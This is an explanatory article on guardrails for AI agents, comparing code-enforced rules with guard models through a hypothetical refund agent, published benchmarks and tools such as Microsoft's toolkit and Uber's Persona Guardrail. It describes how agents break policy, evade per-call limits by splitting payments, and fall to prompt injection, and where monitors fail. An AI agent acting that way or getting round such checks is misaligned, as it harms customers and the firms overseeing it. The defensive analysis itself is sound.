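The first two rows cover the 85% of benchmarks that state no verifiable requirement. A typical general goal is to refuse anything "unsafe", with no definition of the word. Some benchmarks don't state even a general goal. In AgentHarm, for example, an agent is expected to refuse to forge a passport, but is never told that safety takes priority over the user's request.

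Hong and colleagues tried to reconstruct the missing rules from the test data and gave up. In one benchmark, the correct response for a sales assistant is to refuse, on privacy grounds, to say whether a lead is qualified "considering recent discussions", but to answer almost the same question when it is worded "after assessing recent discussions". No rule fits both, and a classifier trained on these labels couldn't learn anything sensible from them either.

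All five benchmarks with checkable rules for every task test agents with a narrow job, and four of the five are about customer service. None of the 55 benchmarks for general-purpose agents has such rules. However, benchmarks reflect what interests researchers. The kettle firm probably has a better source of rules than most of them, because a shop usually has a written refund policy.

### How many requirements code can enforce

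For the second part, Hong and colleagues used the airline policy from τ²-bench, a test of customer-service agents, and the policy from CAR-bench, which tests a car's voice assistant. They added MedAgentBench, which tests an assistant for medical records. It had no safety policy, so they had language models write one. They then judged whether any of six kinds of symbolic guardrail could enforce each requirement in the three policies. The examples below apply these guardrails to the kettle firm.

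| Kind | How it works | Rule for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| API validation | Compares a call's arguments with stored data before the call runs | Refund only an order owned by the verified customer, up to the price paid |
| Schema constraint | Rejects output in the wrong form | A refund call must have an order number and a positive amount |
| Temporal logic | Restricts the order of calls | Allow no refund until the customer has passed the identity check |
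| Information flow | Tracks where data comes from and where it may go | Never send money to a card number that came from an email |
| User confirmation | Has the application, not the model, ask the user | Show the order and amount, and wait for the customer to press a button |
| Response template | Sends fixed wording in place of the model's | After a refund, send a standard message with the amount from the payment record |

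After setting aside sentences that weren't requirements for the agent, they got these totals:

| Policy | Requirements | Enforceable by code |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench | 51 | 42 (82%) |
| CAR-bench | 18 | 17 (94%) |
| MedAgentBench | 57 | 34 (60%) |
| All three | 126 | 93 (74%) |

API validation alone covers about two thirds of the 93. Only five need temporal logic or information flow, which take more work to build and have received most of the academic attention.

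The 74% is a share of requirements in policies chosen or written to be checkable, so we can infer little from it about harms that nobody has put into words. The share is 86% for the two policies that people wrote, and the policy from the language models lowers the overall figure.

Code could not enforce four kinds of requirements: rules about the agent's tone, a ban on made-up information, rules about the order of steps in a conversation, and rules that need common sense. For instance, the airline's agent must not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it. Hong and colleagues point out that code could block the compensation tool until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". A customer who asks for "something for the trouble" would then get nothing, so the firm has to decide whether it prefers a strict rule that code can enforce or a more sensible one that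 it can't.

### Safety and task success with and without the rules

The experiment tested GPT-4o and GPT-5 as agents on the three benchmarks, with another language model playing the user. The agent always had the full policy in its prompt. In one condition, the code rejected forbidden calls and returned the reason to the agent, while in the other it only recorded them.

| Test | Agent | Tasks with a violation, no rules | Tasks completed, no rules | Tasks completed, with rules |
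|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench, 50 tasks | GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| τ²-bench, 50 tasks | GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| CAR-bench, 100 tasks | GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| MedAgentBench, 300 tasks | GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |
| MedAgentBench, 50 tasks with hostile users | GPT-5 | 62% | Not measured | Not measured |

With the rules on, violations fell to zero in every test, but this was guaranteed because the same code defines a violation and blocks it. The third column shows the main finding, which is that without them, even GPT-5 broke an enforceable rule in at least a fifth of tasks, although it was given the policy and users were mostly cooperative. CAR-bench's own score for following the policy, which relies partly on a language model's judgment, rose from 0.83 to 0.97, so the evidence of improvement doesn't depend only on the researchers' definition of a violation.

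The gains in completed tasks on CAR-bench and MedAgentBench are too large to be explained by chance. The gains on τ²-bench were only six tasks for GPT-4o and one for GPT-5, so they could be due to chance. Hong and colleagues think the rules help because an agent whose tool call is rejected is told what was wrong and can try something else, whereas an agent without the rules would have finished with the wrong result.

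A separate test on the same airline tasks supports this. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) added four fixed rules to an agent running on GPT-4o mini and raised its success rate from 29.6% to 42.0%. In a second, larger set of runs, the rate rose from 30.8% to 43.1%. Without the rules, 78% of the failures left the database in the wrong state with no error message, for example because the agent had cancelled a ticket that the policy didn't allow it to cancel.

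Almost all of the gain came from one rule, which blocks ineligible cancellations and was right all 161 times it blocked one. Another rule had a precision of 5%, so about 19 of every 20 calls it blocked were fine. Fixed code makes the same mistake every time, so a builder should log what each rule blocks and read the log before trusting the rule. Reddy and colleagues also found that the rules added little on a set of retail tasks where the tools already refuse forbidden changes. If the kettle firm's refund function already checks the order, adding a second product to check it again is mostly wasted effort.

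Fixed rules don't always improve task success. In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) wrote policies for airline, retail and telecom agents in Lean, a programming language for machine-checked proofs, and tested them with five Qwen models. Average task success was 72.7% without the rules, 70.9% when the agent received an explanation for each rejected call, and 68.9% when it learned only that the call had not run. They don't consider the drop from 72.7% to 70.9% statistically significant. Four of the five models did better with the explanation than without it, so error messages that explain the rejection are worth writing.

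### Permissions and preconditions

Most of this enforcement relies on two kinds of rule. Least-privilege limits restrict which tools and data an agent can use. Preconditions are facts that must be true before a particular call runs, such as that the order belongs to the customer.

Narrower tools can reduce rule-breaking even without preconditions. In the original MedAgentBench, where the agent writes its own web requests to the records system, GPT-5 broke a rule in 39% of tasks. When Hong and colleagues replaced this with eight specific tools, the rate fell to 23%, although the agent also completed slightly fewer tasks. The kettle firm could limit its refund tool to a single input, the order number, so that the model cannot request a £1,000 refund. Partial refunds would then have to be handled by another tool or a person.

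Permissions can also shrink or expire as a task changes or ends. Microsoft has announced permissions of this kind for agents, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft wants to limit AI agents' permissions* (2026). But permissions that are too tight can block legitimate work. In a second benchmark, Sankar and colleagues let agents read records but not change anything. The success rate of direct attacks fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but completion of harmless tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%, because most of those tasks required a change.

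A precondition is only as reliable as the facts it checks. In the guarded version of the airline's cancellation tool, the model supplies a user ID and the code compares it with the ticket owner's ID. If nothing else verifies the supplied ID, a fraudster could pass the check by tricking the agent into supplying the real owner's ID. Sankar and colleagues avoid this by taking facts from the application's records, so the agent can't satisfy a rule by claiming that the customer has agreed. The kettle firm should likewise get the customer's identity from its login system.

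Rules that check one call at a time can also miss a limit broken across several calls. Forrester's *Does Your 'Agent Governance' End Up Governing Everything But The Agent Itself?* describes an agent that gets around a $1,000 limit by splitting a $5,000 payment into five transfers. Its reported solution is to tie each payment to an invoice and allow only one payment per invoice. For the kettle firm, the equivalent is to cap the total refunded on an order. Sankar and colleagues also record a permitted call before it runs, so that an agent can't repeat a refund when the payment service is slow to answer the first request.

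### The case for guard models

Hong and colleagues didn't test a guard model, so their experiment can't show how many of these violations one would have caught. There is a good case for guard models, and much of the evidence for it is in the study's data.

Many harms can't be defined exactly. If an agent tells a customer with a scalded hand that she should have read the manual, a rule that checks the order record will find no errors. A language model can recognize the reply as callous, but nobody knows how to write a rule that can.

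Rules also need an author who knows the subject. Hong and colleagues left out ten of the 34 enforceable rules for MedAgentBench because writing them required medical knowledge, such as the right dosage units for each drug. The author can also get a rule wrong. *NOMOS* (2026), which describes a system that turns written policies into fixed checks, notes that enforcement without judgment will execute a defect exactly as written. Even a short clause can be ambiguous, and the paper reports violations under two readings of a single clause about confirmation. A guard model can use the policy as people wrote it, and its output can partly reflect what they meant.

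The argument is strongest for open-ended agents. Somebody who lets an assistant browse the web, edit files and run commands can't list every acceptable action in advance. In Sankar and colleagues' second benchmark, 13% of the calls their system blocked were stopped because they used tools whose effects it couldn't model, such as general shell commands. A language model could at least have read each command and considered what the user had asked for.

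There is some evidence that models can check tool calls against a policy. *ToolGuardian* (2026) found encouraging results from an open reasoning model used as a judge, as long as it received organized facts, an explicit policy and a fixed answer format. In *AgentPolicyForge* (2026), tests designed to provoke policy violations succeeded 14.8% of the time against Claude Sonnet 5 with the policy in its prompt. With a guard model trained for the job, the rate was 8.2%, and the guard did about as well in domains outside its training. The comparison isn't exact, because the guard judged fixed proposals while the agent could revise its own.

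An 8% failure rate would be a fine result for rude replies but a poor one for payments. If an attacker can try ten times, and each try has an independent 8% chance, the chance that at least one gets through is

$$1 - 0.92^{10} \approx 0.57$$

Real attempts aren't independent, and a firm might notice the first nine. But an attacker gains nothing by repeating a £1,000 request against code that correctly limits the refund to £40.

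A guard model also needs a specification. If the firm tells it to block "unreasonable" refunds, the model has to decide which refunds are unreasonable, and the firm has no standard for checking its decisions. Writing the policy down is most of the work for either kind of check. Once the policy says "no more than the price paid", coding that rule takes a few minutes.

### Which check fits which requirement

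For the kettle firm, the division might look like this:

| Requirement | Suitable check | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Refund no more than the price paid | Code in the refund function | Both numbers are in the firm's records |
| Refund each order only once | Code that keeps a record of refunds | An exact count is enough |
| Get consent before changing an address | A button in the application | The model could misread a vague reply as consent |
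| Promise only what the refund policy allows | A template for routine replies, a guard model for the rest | Templates can't cover every question |
| Treat angry customers politely | A guard model, plus a person reading samples | Politeness depends on context |
| Notice a threat in an email | A guard model | People can word threats in endless ways |
| Decide whether a kettle really arrived cracked | A person, when the sum is large | The firm's data and the email don't settle it |

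A rule written in code is better than a guard model whenever the application holds the relevant facts and the firm can state the rule. If the firm can't state the rule, the choice depends on how much harm a mistake could do. A guard model's occasional errors are tolerable when the result is a bad reply that someone can apologize for. An irreversible action that no clear rule covers should need a person's approval, or the agent shouldn't have the tool that performs it.

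General-purpose agents can use some fixed rules alongside a guard model. Nobody can write rules for everything a coding assistant does, but a builder can still forbid it to send passwords to unknown websites.

### Agent Governance Toolkit, Sage and Pipelock

Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit is a general engine for rules on tool calls. *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* (Microsoft, 2026) announced it in April as seven packages under the permissive MIT license. The central package intercepts each action and checks it against a policy before it runs. Strands Agents' *Agent Governance Toolkit* shows the simplest kind of policy file for its own agent library. The builder lists tools to allow, such as `search`, and tools to deny, such as `delete_file`. A rule can also give the agent guidance instead of blocking the action. A list of tool names wouldn't limit the size of a refund, so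 the kettle firm would need a more detailed rule and code to supply the price paid.

According to Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries*, each of the toolkit's policy checks takes less than a tenth of a millisecond but tests only whether an action is permitted. If the policy allows both reading the customer database and posting to Slack, an agent can post the customer list to a public channel. Microsoft recommends adding a content filter such as Llama Guard. The most dangerous detail is that if a builder installs the toolkit but forgets to load a policy, it allows every action by default, while the dashboard still shows the agent as governed. Builders should turn on strict mode, which denies anything the policy doesn't explicitly allow.

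These limits also qualify Microsoft's claim that the toolkit uses deterministic enforcement to address all ten risks on OWASP's list for agents. In its announcement, Microsoft relies on an intent classifier to address the first risk, an attacker changing the agent's goal. According to the limitations page, the toolkit doesn't detect indirect prompt injection that corrupts an agent's reasoning.

The toolkit is also new. *Agent Governance Toolkit*, an assessment by the consultancy Rubinlake, describes it as a public preview with no cited production deployments and says outside testers published 15 ways to bypass it. Microsoft has since added a policy format meant to work across agent frameworks. The format would suit a company with dozens of agents and a security team better than a firm with one refund function.

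Sage protects the computers of people who use coding agents by sitting between the agents and the operating system. It intercepts shell commands, web requests and file writes in Claude Code, Cursor and OpenClaw, according to Help Net Security's *Open-source tool Sage puts a security layer*. It compares commands with a list of dangerous patterns and looks up web addresses in a reputation service. It also checks whether a software package exists in the public registry and how old it is, which could have helped with a package like the malicious Guardrails AI release. File contents and commands stay on the machine. Sage sends only hashes (short fingerprints) of addresses and packages to the security company Gen Digital, and a builder can turn this off.

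Pipelock scans an agent's network traffic. Help Net Security's *Pipelock* explains that the agent holds the passwords but has no direct network access, while a separate program has network access but no passwords. Everything the agent sends must go through that program, which checks it for 48 kinds of credential, including some in encoded form, and checks the responses for known signs of injection. The program blocks anything it can't scan, but like other pattern checks, it can miss disguised text.

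Joshua Waldrep, who develops Pipelock, objects to tools that the agent itself has to call, because a hijacked agent can stop calling them. A check governs only the actions routed through it, and even the machine-checked guarantee from Sankar and colleagues carries that condition. Pipelock therefore depends on the builder configuring the network to send all the agent's outbound traffic through it. Even then, a £1,000 refund sent to the firm's usual payment service would probably pass, because Pipelock has no information about what the customer paid.

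## Independent tests of open guard models

The kettle firm still needs a guard model for some jobs, such as detecting a threat in an email, and can choose from several free ones. Most of the published scores for these models come from the companies that made them. Other researchers have compared the models side by side but reached different conclusions about which work best.

### Fourteen models ranked by recall

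Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026) tested 14 open models in *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, a paper for a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICLR. They work at Domyn, an AI company that had no model in the comparison. They combined four public datasets into 79,331 English samples, 55% of them unsafe, in eight categories: violence, hate speech, harassment, threats, sexual content, profanity, self-harm and false health information. They removed samples about financial crime, cybercrime and privacy, so the test covers very little of what could go wrong with a refund.

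They ranked the models by recall, arguing that missing harmful content is worse than blocking harmless content. The table shows seven of the 14 models, including WildGuard from the Allen Institute for AI and ShieldGemma from Google. The last column is calculated from the other figures and the number of safe samples.

| Model | Parameters | Recall | Precision | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
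| Qwen3Guard | 4 billion | 84.0% | 68.8% | 46% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard v3 | 8 billion | 77.3% | 74.9% | 31% |
| WildGuard | 7 billion | 73.8% | 72.9% | 33% |
| Granite Guardian | 8 billion | 68.8% | 76.8% | 25% |
| ShieldGemma | 2 billion | 45.5% | 82.2% | 12% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12 billion | 33.3% | 78.5% | 11% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 20 billion | 24.9% | 80.7% | 7% |

Qwen3Guard ranked first on recall but flagged almost half of the safe samples. A program that labels every sample unsafe would have beaten it with a recall of 100%, and its F1 of 71% would have been higher than that of eight of the 14 models. Nemotron has the best F1 and accuracy, and is a better choice than Qwen3Guard for anyone who minds false alarms. False alarms may be more common than the table's last column shows, because a chart in the same paper contradicts it, implying higher rates for every model except Qwen3Guard,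 including about 27% for Llama Guard 4.

Qwen3Guard's first place also depends on Harsh and colleagues' decision to count its "controversial" label as unsafe. If they had counted that label as safe, the model's recall would have been 46.8%, which would have put it tenth. Its precision would have risen to 89%, which implies a false positive rate of about 7%. Qwen3Guard would still have caught nearly twice as many unsafe samples as gpt-oss-safeguard, which has the same false positive rate, so it does well in this test in either mode.

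Larger models did no better than smaller ones. The paper calls the relationship between size and recall inverse, but the correlation it reports is slightly positive (0.21) and, with only 14 models, could easily be due to chance. The results don't justify paying for a larger guard on the assumption that it catches more, but they don't favor small models either.

Llama Guard 4's low scores come mostly from one dataset. It caught 92% and 93% of the unsafe samples in two small sets of harmful requests, but only 22% in RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of text fragments from the web. That dataset supplied 85% of all samples and every safe one. Its labels come from Perspective, an automatic toxicity scorer, so the ranking largely measures how well each guard agrees with another classifier. Perspective had scored both each fragment and the text that followed it, and the researchers averaged the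 two scores. Since they gave the guards only the fragments, some answers may have counted as wrong because of words the guard never received.

### When attacks are rare

More than half of the samples in that test were unsafe, but most real traffic is harmless. Suppose a service receives 100,000 messages, 100 of which are attacks, and its guard has a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 1%. The guard catches 95 attacks and raises 999 false alarms:

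$$\text{precision} = \frac{95}{95 + 999} \approx 9\%$$

Reviewing every flagged message for two minutes would take about 36 hours and find 95 attacks. Raising recall to 100% would hardly change the precision, while halving the false positive rate would raise it to 16%. The false positive rate would have to fall below 0.1% for half of the flagged messages to be real attacks.

A builder can estimate this rate without collecting any attacks by running the guard on old messages that turned out to be harmless. If it flags none of 3,000 typical messages, the true rate is probably below 0.1%. The kettle firm receives that many messages in about three months.

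Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, gives a formula for weighing the two kinds of mistake:

$$R = (1-\pi) \times \text{false positive rate} + \pi \lambda \times \text{miss rate}$$

Hu tested four guard models and six general language models acting as moderators on about 200 items from each of seven public benchmarks. Half the items were harmful. Among the general models, OLMo 2 7B wrongly flagged 10% of harmless items and missed 54% of harmful ones, while Qwen2.5-32B wrongly flagged 19% and missed 9%. Hu finds that OLMo is often the better choice when harmful content is rare, based on a measure that weights misses by how serious they are relative to false alarms.

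That comparison leaves out the option of having no guard, which misses everything but never raises a false alarm. With the kettle firm's 2% share of attacks, the costs per message are:

| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | OLMo 2 7B | Qwen2.5-32B | No guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| 20 | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.40 |

Using no guard at all is the cheapest option until a miss costs about ten times as much as a false alarm. Above that ratio, Qwen2.5-32B is cheapest. OLMo is never the best choice for this firm. The harmless items in these benchmarks often look harmful, so either model would probably raise fewer false alarms on ordinary mail, which would strengthen the case for a guard. A miss that leads to a £1,000 refund costs far more than 20 false alarms, unless the refund function already caps payments.

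### Over-blocking and delay

In *No Free Lunch With Guardrails*, Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2025) tested whole products as well as single models on five sets of attacks and five sets of harmless prompts, and also measured delay. They work for Enkrypt AI, which sells one of the products they compared. They gave a weighted F1 score for each set, and the table averages those scores.

| Guardrail | F1 on harmless prompts | F1 on attacks | Delay in seconds |
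|---|---|---|---|
| Enkrypt AI's hosted service | 94.7% | 93.5% | 0.05 |
| NeMo Guardrails with GPT-4o mini | 86.2% | 92.9% | 0.7–1.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reasoning step by step | 92.6% | 92.0% | 7.9–8.6 |
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | 70.6% | 87.5% | 0.2 |
| Llama Guard | 95.5% | 70.3% | 1.0–1.5 |
| Guardrails AI | 82.8% | 68.2% | 0.35 |
| Azure Content Safety | 96.1% | 36.8% | 0.07 |

Enkrypt's narrow lead over NeMo Guardrails on attacks comes from two test sets that Enkrypt's staff built for this comparison, one of very long prompts and one of advanced jailbreaks. On WildJailbreak, which outside researchers made, NeMo Guardrails scored 91.7% and Enkrypt 84.3%. The Guardrails AI score applies only to the validators the testers ran, so a builder who installs others will get different results.

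An F1 score for harmless prompts is hard to picture, but it converts into a share blocked. If every prompt in a set is harmless and the guard allows a share $a$ of them, the weighted F1 is $2a/(1+a)$. Solving for $a$ gives these rates of over-blocking:

| Guardrail | Prompts that resemble jailbreaks | Shared ChatGPT prompts | Ordinary requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 25% | 5% | 1% |
| Enkrypt AI's hosted service | 24% | 1% | 4% |
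| NeMo Guardrails | 53% | 18% | 3% |
| Guardrails AI | 55% | 36% | 17% |
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | 62% | 94% | 4% |

The second column uses Awesome ChatGPT Prompts, a public collection. Amazon's service blocked almost all of these prompts, probably because many of them tell the model to play a role, as jailbreaks often do. The last column is the most relevant to a shop. A guard that blocks 17% of ordinary requests would stop about 167 of the kettle firm's 980 harmless emails a month.

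Kumar and colleagues conclude that every gain in safety, usefulness or speed worsens another of the three. This is nearly always true when a builder moves the threshold of a single guard, but it doesn't hold when comparing different guards. NeMo Guardrails did better than Guardrails AI on both harmless prompts and attacks, although it was slower. Enkrypt's own staff reported that its service did better than both on all three measures. A builder can therefore gain a lot by switching to a better guard, and only then faces the trade-off.

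Step-by-step reasoning improved results too little in this test to justify the delay. It raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average on attacks from 87.0% to 92.0%, mostly because of better results on very long prompts, but took almost four times as long. With Mistral Large, a prompt that defined each forbidden category in detail scored 87.7% in under two seconds, while step-by-step reasoning scored 83.0% in almost nine. These models are now old and the delays have surely changed, but it still makes sense for builders to try a clearer policy before adding reasoning.

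Because every guard has gaps, builders often install several, and their false alarms accumulate. If five independent checks each have a false positive rate of 2%, and any one of them can block a message, the share of harmless traffic blocked is

$$1 - 0.98^5 \approx 0.096$$

or about 10%. The kettle firm would lose 94 harmless emails a month instead of 20. Real checks tend to make mistakes on the same odd messages, so the true figure lies somewhere between 2% and 10%. If the checks all look for the same thing, the firm could block a message only when two of them flag it, which with independent checks would reduce the rate to about 0.4%. This doesn't work for checks with different jobs. A personal-data detector has nothing to add about a threat.

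The same arithmetic applies when one guard checks a long task repeatedly. *AgentDoG* (2026) ran ordinary guard models on each turn of recorded agent tasks and counted the whole record as unsafe if the guard flagged any turn. If a guard had a 2% false positive rate on each turn and its errors were independent, it would wrongly flag about a third of harmless 20-turn tasks.

### Verdicts that change when documents are added

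Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) means adding retrieved documents to a model's prompt. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether harmless passages in the prompt affect a guard's verdict on the user's message. The study covered Llama Guard 2, 3 and 4, and two general OpenAI models, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, both given Llama Guard's prompt.

Researchers collected 6,795 harmful requests and ran each guard on every request twice, once alone and once with five related passages from Wikipedia. The passages don't make a request less harmful, so the verdict should stay the same. It changed in 10.9% of cases on average, and 72% of the changes were from right to wrong.

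Adding the passages changed individual guards' verdicts 3% to 24% of the time, and Llama Guard 4 had the highest rate. About 90% of its changes were from right to wrong. At those rates, out of 1,000 harmful requests, it would miss about 216 that it had caught without the passages and catch about 24 that it had missed.

They also tested the guards on 54,179 replies from eight language models, and the verdict changed in 8.4% of cases on average. The team labeled 150 of these changes by hand and found that 64% were for the worse. The guards ranked differently on replies than on requests, so a builder who needs a guard for both has reason to test it on both. Llama Guard 4 was the steadiest of the three Llama Guards on replies. gpt-oss-20B, which had been second best on requests, changed its verdict most often on replies, in about 15% of cases.

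One passage was enough to cause most of the changes in verdict, and adding more made little difference. Unrelated passages caused changes too. On 1,569 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, the input guards changed their verdict about 14% of the time, but two thirds of those changes corrected a false alarm. The passages seem to push the guards toward "safe", much as a higher threshold for flagging requests would.

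She and colleagues tried two remedies. Setting gpt-oss-120B to reason longer reduced the changes by only 0.5 percentage points for requests and 1.5 for replies. At the same setting, gpt-oss-20B often used up its token limit before giving a verdict. Telling the guards to ignore the passages reduced the changes on requests for three of the five guards, but for four of the five, a larger share of the changes were for the worse.

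A builder can avoid much of the problem by choosing what to send to the guard. The kettle firm could check the customer's email before adding the refund policy, then check the reply with only the email. Injection scans and faithfulness checks still need the documents. The experiment tested only two families of models and used only encyclopedia passages, so the rates could be quite different for a shop's documents.

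### Why the rankings disagree

Each test has its own definition of harm, which may not match a guard model's policy. In the test by Harsh and colleagues, Llama Guard 4 caught only 12% of the profane samples, while Nemotron caught 85%. Nemotron's hazard list includes profanity and Llama Guard's does not, so letting a swear word through is correct under Llama Guard's rules. Hu found a similar mismatch with ShieldGemma, whose policy covers only four kinds of harm. ShieldGemma missed half of all harmful items, including most of those from BeaverTails, a dataset with 14 categories.

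Tests of models that take a written policy also differ because the testers have to write the policy. Harsh and colleagues gave gpt-oss-safeguard a separate policy for each category. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* used a single broad policy with exceptions for education, news and fiction. In both cases the scores depend on the policy as much as on the model, and the 24.9% recall in Harsh and colleagues' test may partly reflect how their policies were worded. Testers also disagree about which models can take new rules. *TRACE* (2026) lists every version of Llama Guard as unable to use custom categories, although Meta trained the first version to follow edited category lists.

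The threshold for labelling test content harmful matters as much as the guard's own threshold. Harsh and colleagues counted a web fragment as unsafe if its toxicity score was above 0.5. When they raised this threshold from 0.3 to 0.7, the unsafe share of the whole test fell from 91% to 24%, and Qwen3Guard's precision fell from 97% to 34%, although its answers did not change. The top three models kept their order at every threshold. Rankings within a test may therefore be fairly stable even when the scores can't be compared with those from another test.

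Some guard models are also trained on the datasets that testers use. *ThinkGuard* (2025) presents a guard trained mainly on BeaverTails and reports its score on BeaverTails as one of four results. Even if the training and test items are separate, the model has learned what that dataset's labelers count as unsafe, which gives it an advantage over guards that haven't. Hu reports separate results for the benchmarks that overlap with the training data of two guards, WildGuard and Aegis, and more tests should do the same.

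The mix of test data can also change the ranking. *PolyGuard*, a dataset that shares its name with a guard model, was used to compare 19 guards across many fields. Most newer models covered more kinds of risk, but some did worse on common ones, so a new model may beat its predecessor on a broad test but lose to it on a narrow one. Artificial Analysis gave three datasets equal weight in its average, so 450 handwritten prompts counted as much as 5,083 real ones from a chatbot. It partnered with NVIDIA, which has several models in the comparison, but says it did the analysis independently. It also notes that these tests have no common standard.

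### Other languages and agent traces

Most of these tests use only English. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) describes a small guard that its developers tested on 29,053 replies in 17 languages. The guard's average F1 was 83.1%, five points above that of Qwen3Guard's 4-billion-parameter model. In Hindi, though, its F1 fell to 64.2%, and it missed 22.2% of harmful replies, compared with 4.6% in English. The Hindi figures imply a precision of about 55%, so nearly half of the replies it flagged in Hindi were harmless.

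The lead over Qwen3Guard is probably inflated, because the developers used the guard's mistakes on this benchmark as starting points for new training data. The gap between languages is more believable, since it remained after this extra training. It also fits Meta's figures for Llama Guard 4, which has much lower recall outside English.

The main model also offers less protection outside English. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) tested the built-in safeguards of two models and found them slightly weaker in other languages, usually within 10 to 15% of the English results. Resistance to jailbreaks was the weakest area, especially outside English. A shop with Hindi-speaking customers may therefore find both its model and its guard weaker on the same messages, which is a reason to test them together in Hindi.

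Tests on agent traces, the records of an agent's steps, require more of a guard than tests on single messages. *UniGuard* (2026) describes one such test, ATBench, in which the guard must examine the available tools, the tool calls, their results and the agent's final behavior. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) lists ATBench alongside TraceSafe, which tests existing guard models on whole sequences of tool calls. These tests include harms that no single message reveals. For example, an agent may look up an order correctly and write a polite reply, but refund the wrong customer in between.

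The test in *ToolSafe* labels each step of a trace, with a middle category for tool calls that are only potentially unsafe. This is closer to the decision a builder needs, because a verdict on the whole trace comes too late to stop such a refund.

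## A guardrail tuned to one application: Uber's production system

General guard models disagree partly because each uses its own definition of harm. Uber avoids this by writing a separate definition for each of its agents. *Persona Guardrail*, which Uber engineers published in October 2026, describes the system, which now runs on the company's customer-facing agents. Each agent has a list of intents it should serve (an allowlist) and a list of intents it should refuse (a blocklist). A language model checks each user message against the lists before it reaches the agent, and each reply before it reaches the user.

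For the kettle firm's agent, the allowlist might include asking where an order is, reporting a damaged item and requesting a refund. If a customer asked the agent to write a school essay, Llama Guard would pass the request as harmless, but Uber's guardrail would block it because essays aren't on the list. Builders can turn this check off if they would rather have the agent answer such requests or steer the customer back to kettles.

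Uber drafts an allowlist by having a language model read the agent's code, prompts and tools and work out what the agent is for. The guardrail then runs in shadow mode, recording verdicts on real traffic without blocking anything, and Uber adds legitimate requests that the draft missed. Uber also trained a classifier on examples from each agent, but it did worse on agents outside its training data and needed retraining whenever an agent changed. One model can serve every agent when the allowlists are written out.

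The lists don't solve the refund problem, because a demand for £1,000 back on a £40 kettle is a refund request and so matches an allowed intent. The guardrail doesn't inspect tool calls either, although Uber plans to add that check.

### The test on 2,000 turns

Uber tested the design on PAGE, a benchmark it built and released. PAGE covers four imaginary assistants, for office work, Slack, banking and travel, based on the settings in AgentDojo. It contains none of Uber's own traffic. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote much of the text but refused to write attacks, so the team produced most of the attacks from templates.

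The main test has 2,000 turns, each a single user message or agent reply. Of these, 1,004 are harmless and 996 should be blocked, including 500 attacks and 496 requests outside the agent's job. The same model judged the turns under five sets of instructions.

| Instructions to the model | Correctly blocked | Recall | Wrongly blocked | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General description of the agent | 747 | 75.0% | 37 | 3.7% |
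| Allowlist, first draft | 897 | 90.1% | 37 | 3.7% |
| Allowlist, revised once | 949 | 95.3% | 36 | 3.6% |
| Blocklist only | 508 | 51.0% | 87 | 8.7% |
| Revised allowlist and blocklist | 976 | 98.0% | 82 | 8.2% |

Most of the improvement came from blocking requests outside the agent's job. The revised allowlist blocked 202 more turns than the general description did, and about 180 of those were out of scope. Attacks were fairly easy to recognize under any instructions, with recall between 87% and 99%. But the blocklist caught only 14.5% of out-of-scope requests, because it mostly described attacks, and asking a banking assistant to book a hotel doesn't look like an attack. No blocklist could cover every request outside a banking assistant's job, but a builder can describe the job itself in a page.

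The blocklist also stopped more than twice as many harmless turns. The paper doesn't explain why, but a rule against sending money to strangers could easily catch an ordinary bank transfer. Adding the blocklist to the revised allowlist caught 27 more bad turns and blocked 46 more harmless ones. At those rates, the kettle firm would hold back about 45 more harmless emails a month and stop about one more attack every two months. Uber still keeps a shared blocklist of attacks for all its agents, so that when it finds a new attack on one, it can block that attack on the rest.

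The test favors allowlists, because Uber labeled the turns using the same lists that it gave the guardrail. Since PAGE's harmless turns all fit the lists, it also can't measure how often an allowlist fails in the typical way, by blocking a legitimate request that its author forgot. For example, if a manufacturer recalls a kettle and recalls aren't on the list, the guardrail may block the emails that the firm most needs to read, from worried customers asking whether their kettle is affected.

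Uber revised the allowlist after studying the list's mistakes on this test, which could have inflated the score. To check, the team split the data in half, revised the list using one half and tested it on the other. Accuracy rose from 92.4% to 96.0%, so the gain seems real, although both halves came from the same templates and language model.

Another 180 turns, left out of the table, combine a legitimate request with something off-limits. The guardrail blocked 92% of them. Blocking the whole turn makes sense when the off-limits part is an attack, but it would also block a customer's refund request if the same email asked for a scone recipe.

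The team also had several recent language models attack the guardrail over multiple turns. When the attacker had the exact list of allowed intents, the guardrail still blocked over 85% of attacks from the strongest model, and over 90% in all other cases. These figures may be too favorable, because the attacking models refused to write between 17% and 71% of the opening attacks.

### Production traffic and the 100-millisecond limit

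The guardrail runs before and after the agent, so the user waits for both checks. Uber's target is for at least nine in ten checks to take less than 100 milliseconds. Models rented from OpenAI and Anthropic couldn't consistently meet that target because of the time spent on the network and the provider's servers, so Uber runs an open model on its own hardware.

Uber chose Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has about 30 billion parameters but uses only 3 billion of them for each token. In a comparison of five models, it approved 99 to 100% of harmless messages but let through 15% of a set of generic attacks, the most of any model tested. A similar-sized alternative let through 7%, but it approved slightly fewer harmless messages and took a median of 150 milliseconds, compared with 95 for Uber's choice. On the kettle firm's mail, Uber's choice would let through one or two more attacks a month than the alternative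 and block up to 29 fewer harmless emails. That is a reasonable choice when attacks are rare and a missed one does little damage.

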